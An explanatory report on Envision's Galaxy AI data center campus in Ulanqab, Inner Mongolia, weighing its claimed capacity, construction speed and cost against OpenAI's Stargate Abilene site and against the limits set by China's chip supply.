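# China's Galaxy AI data center campus in Inner Mongolia

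## What the Galaxy campus is, and the Stargate site it is compared with

Galaxy is an AI data center campus in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, China. Its owner is Envision, a Chinese company better known for wind turbines. Analysts from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, visited the campus in September and published an account on 7 November 2026. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) reported that Envision plans up to 800 megawatts (MW) of IT capacity there and delivered the first 120 MW within a year at a fifth of US costs. The title refers to Stargate, the American building program that supplies computing power to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

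The technology site Tom's Hardware repeated the figures for a wider readership in *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, but cautioned that a country can have the buildings and the electricity and still lack the chips. Tan and colleagues saw the campus themselves, but several of their illustrations credit Envision as a source, alongside a database of Chinese data centers that SemiAnalysis sells. "800 MW", "delivered" and "a fifth of US costs" can each mean more than one thing, depending on what the speaker counts.

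### How an AI data center is measured and paid for

The industry measures data centers in megawatts because electricity limits how many chips they can run. IT capacity is the power available to the servers and the network gear that links them. Facility power is all the power the site draws, including cooling and losses from converting electricity, so it is always larger. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses the example of a 400 MW site. About 90% of that power, or 360 MW, serves the computing hardware, and the rest goes to cooling, lights and, in this count, networking. Ordinary processors and storage use 48 MW of the 360. That leaves about 312 MW, or about 78% of the site's power, for accelerators, the chips made for AI calculations.

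Galaxy's two headline figures are 800 MW of IT capacity and 2 GW, which sources define differently. In its launch statement of 6 August, Envision (2026) described a campus "designed to scale to over 2GW of capacity" without specifying the kind of capacity. In the business outlet Yicai, *远景科技乌兰察布超级算力枢纽投产，总规划电力容量2GW* (陆, 2026) gave 2 GW as the project's total planned power capacity. The same reporter's English account, *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China* (Lu, 2026), instead described 2 GW of renewable generation backing the data center. Cooling and conversion losses don't explain the difference between 800 MW and 2 GW, because at ChinaTalk's ratio, 800 MW of IT capacity needs only roughly 890 MW of facility power. The larger figure must include something else, perhaps later construction or the wind farms.

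Construction cost per MW covers the building and its power and cooling equipment, but not the servers and chips, which usually cost much more than the building. The research group Epoch AI publishes cost estimates that include chips. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of the Texan campus at $31.2 billion for 824 MW of IT power, or about $38 million per MW. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, an entry on another campus in Galaxy's city, gives $8.4 billion for 221 MW, which is also about $38 million per MW. The match suggests that Epoch AI multiplies capacity by one standard rate, in which case its figures cannot show whether China builds more cheaply. SemiAnalysis's "fifth" means little unless we know whether it compares construction costs alone or costs that include servers and chips.

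Often the building and the chips belong to different companies. A landlord owns the halls and their power and cooling equipment, and a tenant rents them and usually brings its own servers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), says that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of all delivered data center capacity in China and rents nearly all of it. The equipment maker Huawei builds almost all of its data centers itself, while the internet groups Alibaba and Baidu lease more than they build, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. VNET, a data center company listed in the US, is the landlord of the VNET campus in Ulanqab, and Epoch AI thinks the chips there may be ByteDance's.

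When a landlord delivers a data center hall, the room is finished, but the chips may arrive weeks later or much later. 聯合新聞網 cites a July 2026 Goldman Sachs report which found that Chinese customers were moving into new data center space more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce. This is consistent with local figures in the state-run newspaper Global Times, which reports in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* that the high-tech zone around Galaxy has 720,000 server racks built and 460,000 in operation.

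At Galaxy, "delivered" capacity means finished rooms with power and cooling, whether or not anything is running in them. Oracle, the American software and cloud company, appears to use the word differently for Abilene, in Texas. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that 618 MW there had been "delivered to the customer". Oracle owns the chips at Abilene but does not run the buildings, so Epoch AI takes the phrase to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use.

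### Envision and its two tenants

Envision is headquartered in Shanghai and has installed more than 100 GW of wind turbines worldwide. Its affiliate Envision AESC makes batteries and storage systems. Tan and colleagues found an Envision blade factory across the road from the campus. The company builds the wind farms meant to supply Galaxy and a dedicated power line to carry the electricity. It also made the campus's battery storage, designed its low-voltage power modules and helped design its substation. Tan and colleagues call it one of the most vertically integrated companies they have seen, meaning it makes much of what other developers buy.

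According to Tan and colleagues, Envision, a turbine maker, wants to be a data center landlord because data centers create demand for the power and equipment it already produces. Rents alone do not explain the move, since returns on Chinese data center projects are thin. Inner Mongolia has far more wind power than its people and industry can use, and government policy encourages companies to bring new demand to the region. Envision had already done this in Chifeng, another city in Inner Mongolia, where it built a 2 GW off-grid system of wind, solar and storage to power an ammonia plant. A small pilot data center runs on the same system, and Galaxy applies the idea on a larger scale.

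陆 reports that electricity accounts for about 80% of an AI data center's day-to-day running costs, excluding chip purchases. A landlord with its own wind farms can try to reduce this expense, which adds to the attraction.

Envision presents Galaxy as the first flagship of Mission Gobi, a plan it announced in June 2026 for 5 GW of AI data centers in deserts and other arid regions around the world by 2030. At the launch in Paris, Envision's Lei Zhang argued that AI was exposing a structural bottleneck in energy systems (Envision, 2026). That may well be true, though a seller of energy systems would be expected to say so. The commercial motive explains more, because it accounts for why a company would accept a thin return on the building itself. It also means that a developer with no turbines or batteries to sell may not be as willing to build cheaply.

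BloombergNEF analysts see Envision's project as part of a rush by Chinese companies into a market that telecom operators and internet giants have dominated until now, according to a secondhand account in 聯合新聞網's *全球最大AI算力設施落腳內蒙 面積約20個足球場大*.

Nobody has publicly named Galaxy's tenants. Tan and colleagues mention only two "internet giants". Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* reports that the first 120 MW goes to two unnamed local tech giants, and Envision's launch statement mentions no customers. ByteDance, Alibaba and the video company Kuaishou have a presence in Ulanqab, but so do many others, and an office or server hall elsewhere in the city doesn't show that a company leases space at Galaxy.

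All four phases of the campus are built-to-suit, meaning that Envision builds each to the specification of a tenant who has committed to it in advance. Those commitments matter in a market where, as Everlyn and colleagues note, vacancy is high and developers compete hard on price. But they do not mean that chips have been installed, and while the tenants remain anonymous, outsiders cannot ask them what they have installed or when they will switch it on.

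### Ulanqab

Ulanqab lies about 350 km northwest of Beijing, less than two hours away by high-speed train. It used to be known as China's potato capital. Its population of 1.7 million is small by Chinese standards, and *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?* (Xu, 2026) calls it an insignificant town for that reason. Galaxy stands in the city's Chahar High-tech Zone, where an Apple Boulevard now runs alongside an Alibaba Boulevard and a Huawei Boulevard, according to *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*, a feature by the state news agency Xinhua carried by Global Times.

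Much of Ulanqab's appeal as a data center site is its climate. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) lists the city's average annual temperature of 4.3°C, dry air and altitude of 1,500 metres as natural advantages for cooling. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and in warm weather most data centers need chillers to remove it, machines that refrigerate water to temperatures outside air can't reach. In Ulanqab, outside air can provide the cooling for nearly ten months of the year. The grassland is also windy, and Lu reports that renewable sources made up two-thirds of the city's installed generating capacity by the end of 2025.

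Distance from users used to count against such places. Online shopping, payments and games need quick responses, which favoured sites close to big cities. For Beijing, that meant Zhangjiakou, which is nearer than Ulanqab. Training an AI model tolerates more delay, because the heavy traffic runs between chips in the hall and no customer is waiting for each answer. A signal takes about four milliseconds to travel from Ulanqab to Beijing and back. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* cites the head of Alibaba's data center operations as saying this is now close enough for training and for some of the work of answering users. Alibaba Cloud runs nearly half of Ulanqab's data centers, according to Caixin Global, so he has an interest in the place but also more experience than most of what it costs to operate there.

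The government also encourages building data centers inland through Eastern Data, Western Compute, a national programme to move computing to regions with spare land and cheap power. Beijing unveiled it in 2021, according to Mint's *China’s AI power play*, and launched it the following year. Lu lists Ulanqab as one of the programme's eight hubs. The manager of Envision's data center business said the company chose the city for its hub status, short network delay and wind.

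### Stargate Abilene, and two other things called Stargate

Tan and colleagues call Inner Mongolia the "West Texas" of China, and they compare Galaxy with Stargate Abilene, a campus outside Abilene in West Texas. Crusoe, an American data center developer, built the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The site's eight buildings have 103 MW of IT power each, or 824 MW in total, so the comparison with Galaxy is fair on planned IT capacity. Galaxy's first phase of 120 MW is a little larger than a single Abilene building.

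Abilene was much closer to completion than Galaxy when the comparison appeared. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements that the last two Abilene buildings began operating around 1 November 2026, six days before SemiAnalysis published. Epoch extrapolated that date from how long an earlier building took, so it could be off by some weeks, but the other six buildings were in use by September, with Nvidia chips in them. At that point, one of Galaxy's four phases had been delivered and the rest were under construction.

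Abilene is also only the first site in Stargate, a private programme, announced at $500 billion, to build AI data centers across the United States and abroad. Epoch AI's estimate of Abilene's full cost is about 6% of that sum. When Galaxy opened in August, Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) noted that some media outlets were calling it the Chinese equivalent of the whole $500 billion project. As a single campus, Galaxy could not match the whole programme even at its full planned size. SemiAnalysis's title is less precise than its text, which likens Galaxy only to Abilene's core campus.

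In 2025 the press had already given the name "Stargate of China" to a different project in Wuhu, a city on the Yangtze in eastern China. Tom's Hardware's *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape*, which draws on the Financial Times, traces the phrase to an executive at one of the project's suppliers. The project would turn rice fields on a 760-acre island into data centers for Huawei and the three state telecom carriers, close enough to Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing to serve users there quickly. Envision is not one of the four companies. According to the same article, China has designated Ulanqab to supply computing power to Beijing and Tianjin.

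## Three readings of the campus

Envision, SemiAnalysis and China's state media present Galaxy as evidence that China builds AI data centers faster and more cheaply than the United States. Epoch AI and Goldman Sachs, writing about Chinese data centers in general, think the country has plenty of data halls and electricity but not enough chips. Several news outlets are more cautious about Galaxy itself, because most of its figures come from Envision or SemiAnalysis and nobody has published the figures needed to settle the question.

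### The integration argument

Galaxy's supporters credit its speed and low cost to a company that makes nearly everything itself:

1. An AI data center cannot run without power, cooling and a building, and these increasingly limit how fast AI can grow.
2. A company that makes the power, the equipment and the building can deliver them sooner and for less than a developer who buys each from a supplier.
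3. Envision is such a company, and it delivered Galaxy's first phase at a fifth of US costs.
4. Some of Galaxy's designs already run, while American companies are still planning theirs.
5. So China can build AI sites faster and more cheaply than the United States, in some cases with newer equipment.

The claim about what limits AI comes from Envision, which says that at the August launch Ricky Zheng, who runs its data center business, named power, network performance and energy efficiency as the growing constraints. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times (2026) that Envision had built power engineering into the computing site, which lets an energy company control its electricity costs. The claim about designs comes from Tan and colleagues, who saw one hall running on 800-volt direct current and wrote that the same architecture was "still on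 the US roadmap". That fairly describes American plans, since Nvidia intends its own 800-volt system to support very dense racks from 2027.

The supporters disagree about why China builds so fast. Tan and colleagues marvel at Envision's integration but also mention the large supply of construction workers. Global Times credits China's "institutional advantages" and quotes the technology analyst Ma Jihua, who says that the government planned a national computing network and private companies followed with their own money. Everlyn and colleagues point to ample power and labor and the absence of public protest. They also report that Chinese developers routinely finish sites nearly as large as Galaxy's first phase in under a year. If developers with no turbine factory build just as quickly, integration cannot be the main reason Galaxy went up fast, though it could still explain part of the low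 cost.

Envision has the most to gain from this reading. Galaxy is a showroom for its products as well as a data center, and Envision received the SemiAnalysis visitors there. Zheng told Lu that the company would turn its experience in Ulanqab into a replicable technical solution and export it. In a statement of 2 November, Envision (2026) offered the 800-volt installation as a reference for the rest of the industry.

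SemiAnalysis had better access than anyone else who has written about the campus at length in English. It also has a commercial interest, since it launched its database of Chinese data centers only six weeks before the Galaxy report. The database is easier to sell if customers believe they have misjudged the market, and Everlyn and colleagues open the report by calling it a lazy assumption that China's data centers are empty. But those customers pay for accuracy, so a badly wrong figure would hurt the business.

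On their visit, Tan and colleagues could watch a hall run and see how much of the site was still under construction, but not what it had cost. The "fifth" must therefore rest on Envision's accounts, SemiAnalysis's own modelling, or both. Enerdata had already picked up the 120 MW figure and the existence of two tenants from coverage of the August launch, so neither originated with the visit. The outlets that repeat these numbers may all be relying on Envision.

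The state-run Global Times took its figures and its photograph of the campus from Envision. Its article dismisses Western doubts about Chinese AI as far-fetched and adds a national explanation for Galaxy, but it provides no independent evidence about the campus.

Some Americans have their own reasons to stress how fast China builds. The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* reports that OpenAI has warned Washington of an "electron gap" with China while urging it to build power capacity faster. OpenAI needs that capacity for its own data centers.

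### The chip argument

Epoch AI and, in press accounts, Goldman Sachs start from what goes inside the halls:

1. How much computing a data center provides depends on how many accelerators it holds and how much work each can do.
2. China has abundant electricity and builds halls quickly, so neither is its main constraint.
3. US export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, while Chinese chips are scarce and do less work for the same power.
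4. As a result, even a leading Chinese site can be far behind. Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.
5. So a cheap campus adds less computing than its megawatts suggest.

The Horinger comparison comes from Cottier and Bye's (2026) study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Elsewhere, Epoch AI attributes the weakness of Huawei's chips to the older manufacturing processes the company has to use. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the Financial Times and Goldman Sachs, also concludes that China can supply the land, power and labor, and that chips are the one serious obstacle left.

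The 7% figure makes the chip gap look larger than it is. Colossus 2 draws several times as much power as Horinger, so it would have more computing capacity even if both sites used the same chips. Computing capacity per megawatt would be a better measure of the gap. Horinger is also a Huawei site full of Huawei chips, whereas Galaxy's tenants are internet companies that may have bought chips from other suppliers.

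Epoch AI does not build data centers or sell equipment for them, which makes it a more disinterested source than Envision. But its researchers work at a distance, using models to turn images and documents into estimates. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye estimated each building's power from the cooling equipment they could see, and inferred the chips from Huawei's estimated sales. Because they could count cooling towers but not servers, their stated range for Horinger's computing is wide, with the top about four times the bottom.

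The investment bank Goldman Sachs writes for investors, and its research on China reaches the public mainly through news reports. 世界新聞網's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* (2026) reports the bank's finding that Chinese accelerators deliver only a fraction of the computing that imported ones do for the same power. In Asianet Newsable's *China AI data centres shift focus from expansion to returns*, the bank advises investors on how to earn a good return and describes the next stage of investing as "less about securing MW capacity". This says little about whether China has enough halls, so it is weaker support for the chip argument than it may seem.

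On the other side, Samantha Dart, who helps lead commodities research at Goldman, said in January 2026 that China could overtake the United States in AI if American power shortages worsened, according to 陳 in *AI資料中心引爆電力危機*. Her view only makes sense if electricity matters as well as chips.

### The disclosure argument

The more cautious reports make no prediction about who is ahead. Their argument concerns what anyone outside Envision and its tenants can know:

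1. To judge an AI data center, outsiders need to know how much of it is running, what chips it holds and how efficiently it uses power.
2. Envision has mostly published plans. It designed Galaxy for up to one million accelerators but has not said how many are there now.
3. The claim about cost comes from a single research firm.
4. No independent party has published measurements of the new power system.
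5. So Galaxy may be as good as its supporters believe, but outsiders cannot yet confirm it.

According to EconoTimes' *Envision Activates 800 V DC System for AI Workloads in China* (2026), Envision has not disclosed details including operating capacity, live computing load and the number of connected accelerators. The article also cites a Caixin report that contractors were still working on the first phase in late October. Udinmwen (2026), in TechRadar's *Has China cracked the AI data center power problem?*, found no independently verified figures for efficiency, cost or savings. The efficiency figure in the Russian article *КПД превысил 98% при мощности 3 ГВт* (2026) comes from Envision itself.

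The Spanish technology site Xataka warns against confusing the main building, the campus around it and the capacity Envision hopes to add later. It also points out that Envision gives the campus's planned computing total in petaflops (a measure of calculations per second) without stating the precision, which is the number of digits a chip carries through each calculation. Chips work faster at lower precision, so the same hardware can produce very different totals, and nobody can fairly compare Envision's figure with another site's.

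These outlets have no evident stake in Galaxy, but they have little access to it and rely heavily on Envision's statements and on each other. Caixin went further and found a contractor's update that Envision had not advertised. Missing information is weak evidence that something is wrong, because data center tenants often don't disclose their chips and workloads, and export controls give tenants in China another reason not to.

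Al Jazeera's open-source investigators followed the construction of the campus in satellite images, according to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists Galaxy as operational from 1 November, with an estimated 118 MW of power. That is very close to the 120 MW that Envision publicized at the launch, but Epoch AI uses company disclosures as well as images, so the two numbers may share a source. Satellite images can confirm that the buildings exist, but not which chips they contain.

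### Why cheap halls and scarce chips can coexist

The integration argument and the chip argument sound like opposites, but they are mostly about different quantities. A simple formula separates them:

Computing = IT capacity × share of that capacity with chips installed × computing per megawatt of installed chips

SemiAnalysis and Envision make claims about how fast IT capacity grows and what it costs. Epoch AI and Goldman Sachs are concerned with how quickly the halls fill and how powerful the chips are. China could add capacity faster than any other country and still gain little computing if the halls fill slowly or the chips are weak. ChinaTalk compared the two countries and found that construction is cheaper in China, but that a dollar buys more computing in the United States because of the chips. The Straits Times likewise describes the United States as waiting for power infrastructure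 and China as facing limits on chips.

Cheap buildings and power are also more valuable to a country restricted to weak chips than to one that can buy the best. A chip that does a third as much work per watt needs three times the IT capacity for the same result.

Envision makes a version of this point, saying it built Galaxy for companies that need to use Chinese chips on a large scale. An industry account in 聯合新聞網 describes the plan as gathering a million accelerators in one building so that their combined output makes Chinese chips more competitive. Zheng compared the chips to an army that needs a base, rations and an unbroken supply line, according to OhmyNews' *100만 GPU 시대, 현실로 만든 중국의 '시스템 엔지니어링'*.

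This is a good way to make up for weak chips if the network can make so many of them work together. It does not help with a shortage, because a hall without chips can't compute anything, however cheap it was to build. The two camps disagree about how serious the shortage is. Everlyn and colleagues say developers have built and filled AI data centers remarkably fast despite scarce chips and high vacancy. Goldman Sachs's finding that move-ins are slow is evidence against this.

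Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos* complicates both readings by citing a Chinese research academy's estimate that only 36.8% of the country's AI computing capacity was in use in 2025. The estimate does not refute SemiAnalysis, since full halls can contain idle machines, but it makes the filled halls less impressive. It is also hard to reconcile with a chip shortage, since a country short of computing would be expected to use most of what it has. Location may explain some of the low use, as much of the demand is in eastern cities, far from the new sites. The figure is also a national average from before this year's surge in spending, so Galaxy could be using much more or much less of its capacity.

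### Where the readings part

The disagreements come down to six questions about Galaxy:

- **How much has Envision built, and how fast?** Supporters speak of a campus in operation, while Caixin's report suggests that even the first phase needed more work.
- **Did it cost a fifth of an American data center?** The answer depends on what SemiAnalysis counted on each side.
- **Where does the electricity come from?** If the public grid supplies much of it, Envision's ownership of wind farms explains less of Galaxy's advantage.
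- **Are the power and cooling systems better than conventional ones?** Running a design before American companies do is an achievement, but it does not show that the design saves energy or money.
- **Which chips can the halls hold, and how much computing do they give?** The chip argument depends on this more than on anything Envision has built.
- **Can others repeat the approach?** Envision hopes to sell it abroad, but cheap labor, strong wind and state planning do not come with the equipment.

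## How much has been built, and how fast

By early November 2026, Envision had finished about 120 MW at Galaxy, or 15% of the planned 800 MW. The work took 12 to 15 months, depending on whether the first phase was finished in August, as SemiAnalysis reported, or only in late October. Either would be quick, although the first building at Stargate Abilene took about 16 months including its chips. If Envision keeps to its schedule, the two campuses will have taken about the same time to go from bare ground to full size.

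### From 120 MW to 3 GW

Phase one's 120 MW is the only part of the campus that SemiAnalysis describes as delivered. Tom's Hardware reports an expected load of 240 MW for phases one and two together, which makes them about equal in size. Tan and colleagues expect the full 800 MW by the end of 2027. Phases three and four would have to account for the remaining 560 MW, or 70% of the total, and average more than twice the size of phase one.

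Envision's own figures are much larger. The company gave a total of 2 GW in August and 3 GW by early November, when EconoTimes reported its plans. According to Tan and colleagues, 3 GW is the sum of all Envision's data center plans in Inner Mongolia, of which Galaxy is only the first. The campus almost certainly did not grow by half in three months, and Envision gave the same maximum of one million chips with both totals, which fits their explanation. The 2 GW figure is harder to interpret because, according to Lu, it refers to the power supply. No source gives a date for building more than 800 MW at Galaxy.

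Some of the launch coverage made the campus sound finished. Enerdata put "2 GW AI data centre" in its headline, although it explained in the article that Envision had commissioned only the initial phase. Global Times reported that the whole industrial park had been "completed and put into operation". A month later, Tan and colleagues found that construction was still in full swing on everything beyond the first phase.

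An official planning document puts the project's total load at about 480 MW, much less than 800 MW, with 160 MW due to start up in 2026 and 320 MW in 2027. The document is an environmental impact report on the 220-kilovolt substation that would supply the campus. Inner Mongolia Lanji Environmental Technology, a consultancy, prepared it for Envision's local subsidiary in December 2025. These loads should include cooling, so 160 MW is plausible for 120 MW of IT capacity, though on the high side.

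A 480 MW supply cannot support 800 MW of servers, which would need roughly 890 MW at the ratio ChinaTalk uses. The substation could not carry that much either, because even its final design has only three transformers, each rated at 160 megavolt-amperes, for a combined maximum of about 480 MW. Either Envision enlarged the campus after December 2025, or the 800 MW includes buildings outside the project described in the substation report. In both cases, Envision needs much more electrical equipment by the end of 2027 than the report covers.

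### When construction began

*Envision Galaxy Campus*, an entry in the online directory Data Center Map, gives a construction schedule of April 2025 to December 2027. It describes a computing center, an operations building and a substation, with a total floor space of 130,000 square metres, of which Envision's main building accounts for 120,000. The table combines this schedule with the other available dates.

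| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2025 | Local officials register the project | Substation report |
| April 2025 | Scheduled start of construction | Data Center Map |
| July 2025 | Satellite images show farmland and a small village | Al Jazeera, via Lebanon24 |
| December 2025 | Phase one awaits environmental approval; construction officially not begun | Substation report |
| March–September 2026 | Scheduled construction of the substation | Substation report |
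| 6 August 2026 | Envision announces the commissioning of the campus | Envision |
| September 2026 | SemiAnalysis visitors see a 5 MW hall at work | Tan and colleagues |
| 24 October 2026 | A contractor reports continuing work on phase one | Caixin, via EconoTimes |
| Late October 2026 | Customers receive phase one | Al Jazeera, via Lebanon24 |
| April–June 2027 | Phase two due | Lebanon24 |
| End of 2027 | Full campus due | Tan and colleagues |

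April 2025 was evidently only the planned start date. Fields and a village still covered the site in July, so major work cannot have begun before then.

It is harder to say how much later it began. According to the substation report, phase one had not started in December 2025. If that were literally true, Envision would have built 120 MW in little more than seven months, and a company so keen to advertise its speed would surely have mentioned it. It would also contradict Al Jazeera's report that construction took about 15 months. The statement more likely refers to the project's formal status. The environmental authorities had reviewed phase one but not yet approved it, and clearing or levelling the land may not have counted as construction.

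The report contains a few hints of earlier activity. It assigns the substation's workers to phase one's construction camp, about 50 metres away. On 25 December 2025, technicians recorded noise of 61 to 64 decibels around the substation plot by day and about 48 at night. The daytime level in the nearest village, 123 metres away, was only 51. Construction machinery would produce that pattern, but Envision's turbine factory next door might too.

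The end of July 2025 is therefore the most sensible starting point for measuring how fast Envision has built. The date could be off by a few weeks, but it comes from images of the site rather than a schedule or a form.

### Whether Envision delivered phase one within a year

SemiAnalysis's claim of "within a year" would be true, give or take a few weeks, if the year is counted from the end of July 2025 and the handover came in early August 2026. It is unclear how much Envision handed over in August.

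Envision announced the commissioning of the campus on 6 August but did not say how much capacity was available at the time, and it described what the main building will do "once fully operational". The first 120 MW has been allocated to two tenants, but this does not show that it has been delivered, because a landlord can allocate space long before it is ready.

The substation's schedule is another reason for caution, because its builders expected to finish in September, a month after the commissioning. They may have finished early, since Tan and colleagues report that the campus has a prefabricated substation, which is quicker to build. If not, the first halls must have opened on another power supply. The campus had some power by September, when the SemiAnalysis visitors saw the 5 MW hall running, but that hall is only about 4% of phase one.

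The two reports from late October contradict SemiAnalysis but are consistent with each other. According to Caixin, the contractor was still building and commissioning phase one on 24 October. Customers received it at the end of that month, according to Lebanon24's account of the Al Jazeera investigation. Epoch AI's data center updates also list Galaxy as operating from 1 November.

These three sources are not independent confirmations. Satellite images can't show a handover, so Al Jazeera must have got that date from a person or a document, and Epoch AI relies partly on company statements. The contractor's update is the best evidence of the three, because a contractor has little reason to falsely report that work is unfinished.

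Most of these accounts would be consistent if the campus opened in stages. Large data centers often open hall by hall, and Abilene opened building by building. Envision may have handed over the first halls in August, when it said the campus opened, while the contractor was still working on the rest, and the last in late October. SemiAnalysis's claim would then overstate the speed of construction, because only part of the 120 MW would have been ready within a year and the whole phase would have taken about 15 months.

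Alternatively, Envision may have delivered every hall in August while the contractor was still finishing shared equipment or work for the tenants. Caixin's report does not rule this out, because it did not establish how much capacity was running. Staged delivery seems more likely, mainly because the substation's schedule also supports it.

Al Jazeera reports a capacity of about 200 MW for phase one, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 MW figure. If 200 MW were the facility's total power, cooling and losses would take two-fifths of the electricity, far too much for a data center in a cold, dry city. It might be the rating of the supply equipment, including spare capacity. The 120 MW figure is a safer measure of IT capacity.

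### The comparison with Abilene

Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, says construction there began in June 2024, the first two buildings had power within a year, and the first phase was live on 30 September 2025 (Crusoe, 2025). Epoch AI counts from the clearing of the land at the end of May 2024 and considers a building operational only when it thinks the chips inside are ready to use. By this stricter standard, the first building was operational in late September 2025 and the second on 24 December.

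The table counts months from Epoch AI's starting date for Abilene and from the end of July 2025 for Galaxy.

| IT capacity reached | Abilene, chips ready | Galaxy, halls delivered |
|---|---|---|
| First 103 MW (Abilene) or 120 MW (Galaxy) | 16 months | 12–15 months |
| 206 MW or about 240 MW | 19 months | 20–23 months (planned) |
| 412 MW | 24 months | no date published |
| 618 MW | 27 months | no date published |
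| 824 MW or 800 MW | 29 months | 29 months (planned) |

Galaxy was ahead of Abilene at the first stage, but its second phase is due later in the project than Abilene's second building was, and the total times are equal. Envision therefore plans to finish no faster than Crusoe and Oracle appear to have done already. Abilene's final date is an estimate, but an error of a few weeks would not change the comparison much.

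The columns also favour Galaxy because only Abilene's figures include the time taken to install chips. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips to Abilene in June 2025, about 13 months after the land clearing, while workers were still fitting out the first building. That building's halls probably took 13 to 16 months to finish, close to Galaxy's 12 to 15. If Galaxy's tenants also need about three months to fill a hall, its first phase will have taken 15 to 18 months to reach the stage that Abilene's first building reached in 16.

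Abilene may have been unusually fast for an American project, though. Világgazdaság reports that new data centers typically take 12 to 18 months in China and 18 to 24 months in the United States. The article draws on both the Financial Times and Goldman Sachs, and doesn't make clear which of them supplied these ranges or how large a typical project is. If the ranges are roughly right, an ordinary project takes about six months less in China. Galaxy's first phase was quick even for China, but Abilene's first building took less than 18 months, so comparing the two understates the difference between the countries.

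At least one American site has gone up faster than either. According to an earlier SemiAnalysis report on Colossus 2, xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis on 7 March 2025 and had 119 chillers on site by 22 August, enough to cool about 200 MW. The equivalent work at Abilene took 15 months, according to the same report. xAI had a great advantage in starting with an existing building, and installed chillers are not a working data center, although some racks were in place by July. Still, xAI got most of the way to 200 MW in under six months, so Galaxy's first phase is not evidence that only China can build this quickly.

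### The 680 MW still to come

Envision has 14 to 17 months to add the remaining 680 MW, depending on whether the count starts in October or August 2026. It would need to add 40 to 49 MW a month. Abilene averaged about 55 MW a month after its first building opened, so the overall pace looks manageable.

The schedule is difficult because so much of the capacity comes at the end. If phase two arrives in the second quarter of 2027, Envision would have to deliver the 560 MW of phases three and four in the following six to nine months, or 62 to 93 MW a month. That would roughly match the fastest stretch of the Abilene project in the US, whose second half came online at about 78 MW a month by Epoch AI's dates.

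It can do this only by building the large phases at the same time as phase two. It seems to be trying, since work on the rest of the campus was already under way in September 2026. Another developer, VNET, is attempting something similar in the same city, Ulanqab. Epoch AI projects that VNET's campus will grow from 221 MW to 700 MW by the third quarter of 2027, adding nearly 480 MW in less than a year. This is also a forecast, but it suggests that outside analysts don't consider such a pace unrealistic there.

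The end-2027 date for Galaxy is therefore plausible, but the first phase alone is weak evidence for it. Envision built 120 MW in about a year and now has to build more than four times as much in six months or slightly longer. Phase two will be an early test, because if it is finished after June 2027, less than six months will remain before the deadline for the whole campus.

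## Whether it cost a fifth of an American data center

Galaxy's first phase probably cost between a sixth and a quarter as much to build as a comparable American site, so SemiAnalysis's figure of a fifth is believable. That figure covers only the building and its power and cooling equipment. At least one other Chinese landlord builds for about the same price, so the low cost is better evidence about Chinese construction in general than about Envision.

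### Where the figure comes from

Tan and colleagues state the ratio in the free part of their report without giving a dollar amount or listing what they counted. They examine construction costs more closely in the paid part. Most outlets that spread the claim added nothing to it. 中金在线's *对标美国“星际之门”，SemiAnalysis* (2026), an admiring retelling on a Chinese investors' site, repeats the ratio but gives no price.

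The only public dollar figure for Galaxy's construction cost is secondhand. Edison's *China Is Building a Massive AI Data Center to Rival America's Stargate* reports that SemiAnalysis estimated the cost at below $3 million per MW, which implies about $15 million per MW for an American site if the one-fifth ratio is right. The article also includes details about wind farms and electricity prices that are missing from the free part of SemiAnalysis's report, so the figure probably comes from the paid part. The article contains at least one error, mistaking Envision's 3 GW of plans for the pipeline of all Inner Mongolia, which SemiAnalysis puts at 25 GW.

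At that price, which is too low to include servers, phase one cost about $360 million and all 800 MW would cost about $2.4 billion. No public source says whether the figure includes land, the substation, the wind farms, the batteries, backup power or fitting out the halls for tenants.

### What American data centers cost

Abilene's published budget is $15 billion, from a joint venture between Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Fierce Network's *Crusoe starts phase 2 of 1.2 GW AI data center build*. Oracle owns the chips, so the money is presumably for the site alone. At 1.2 GW, that is $12.5 million per MW.

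However, the 1.2 GW is facility power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the facility power of each of Abilene's eight buildings at 147 MW, or 1,176 MW in total. Only 824 MW of that is IT capacity. The same $15 billion divided by 824 MW is $18.2 million per MW.

SemiAnalysis measures Galaxy in IT capacity. If its $3 million figure is also per MW of IT capacity, it should be compared with $18.2 million, which means Galaxy cost about a sixth as much. Comparing it with $12.5 million per MW of facility power would give about a quarter. Using facility power also makes inefficient sites look cheaper, because the extra megawatts they need for cooling lower their cost per MW.

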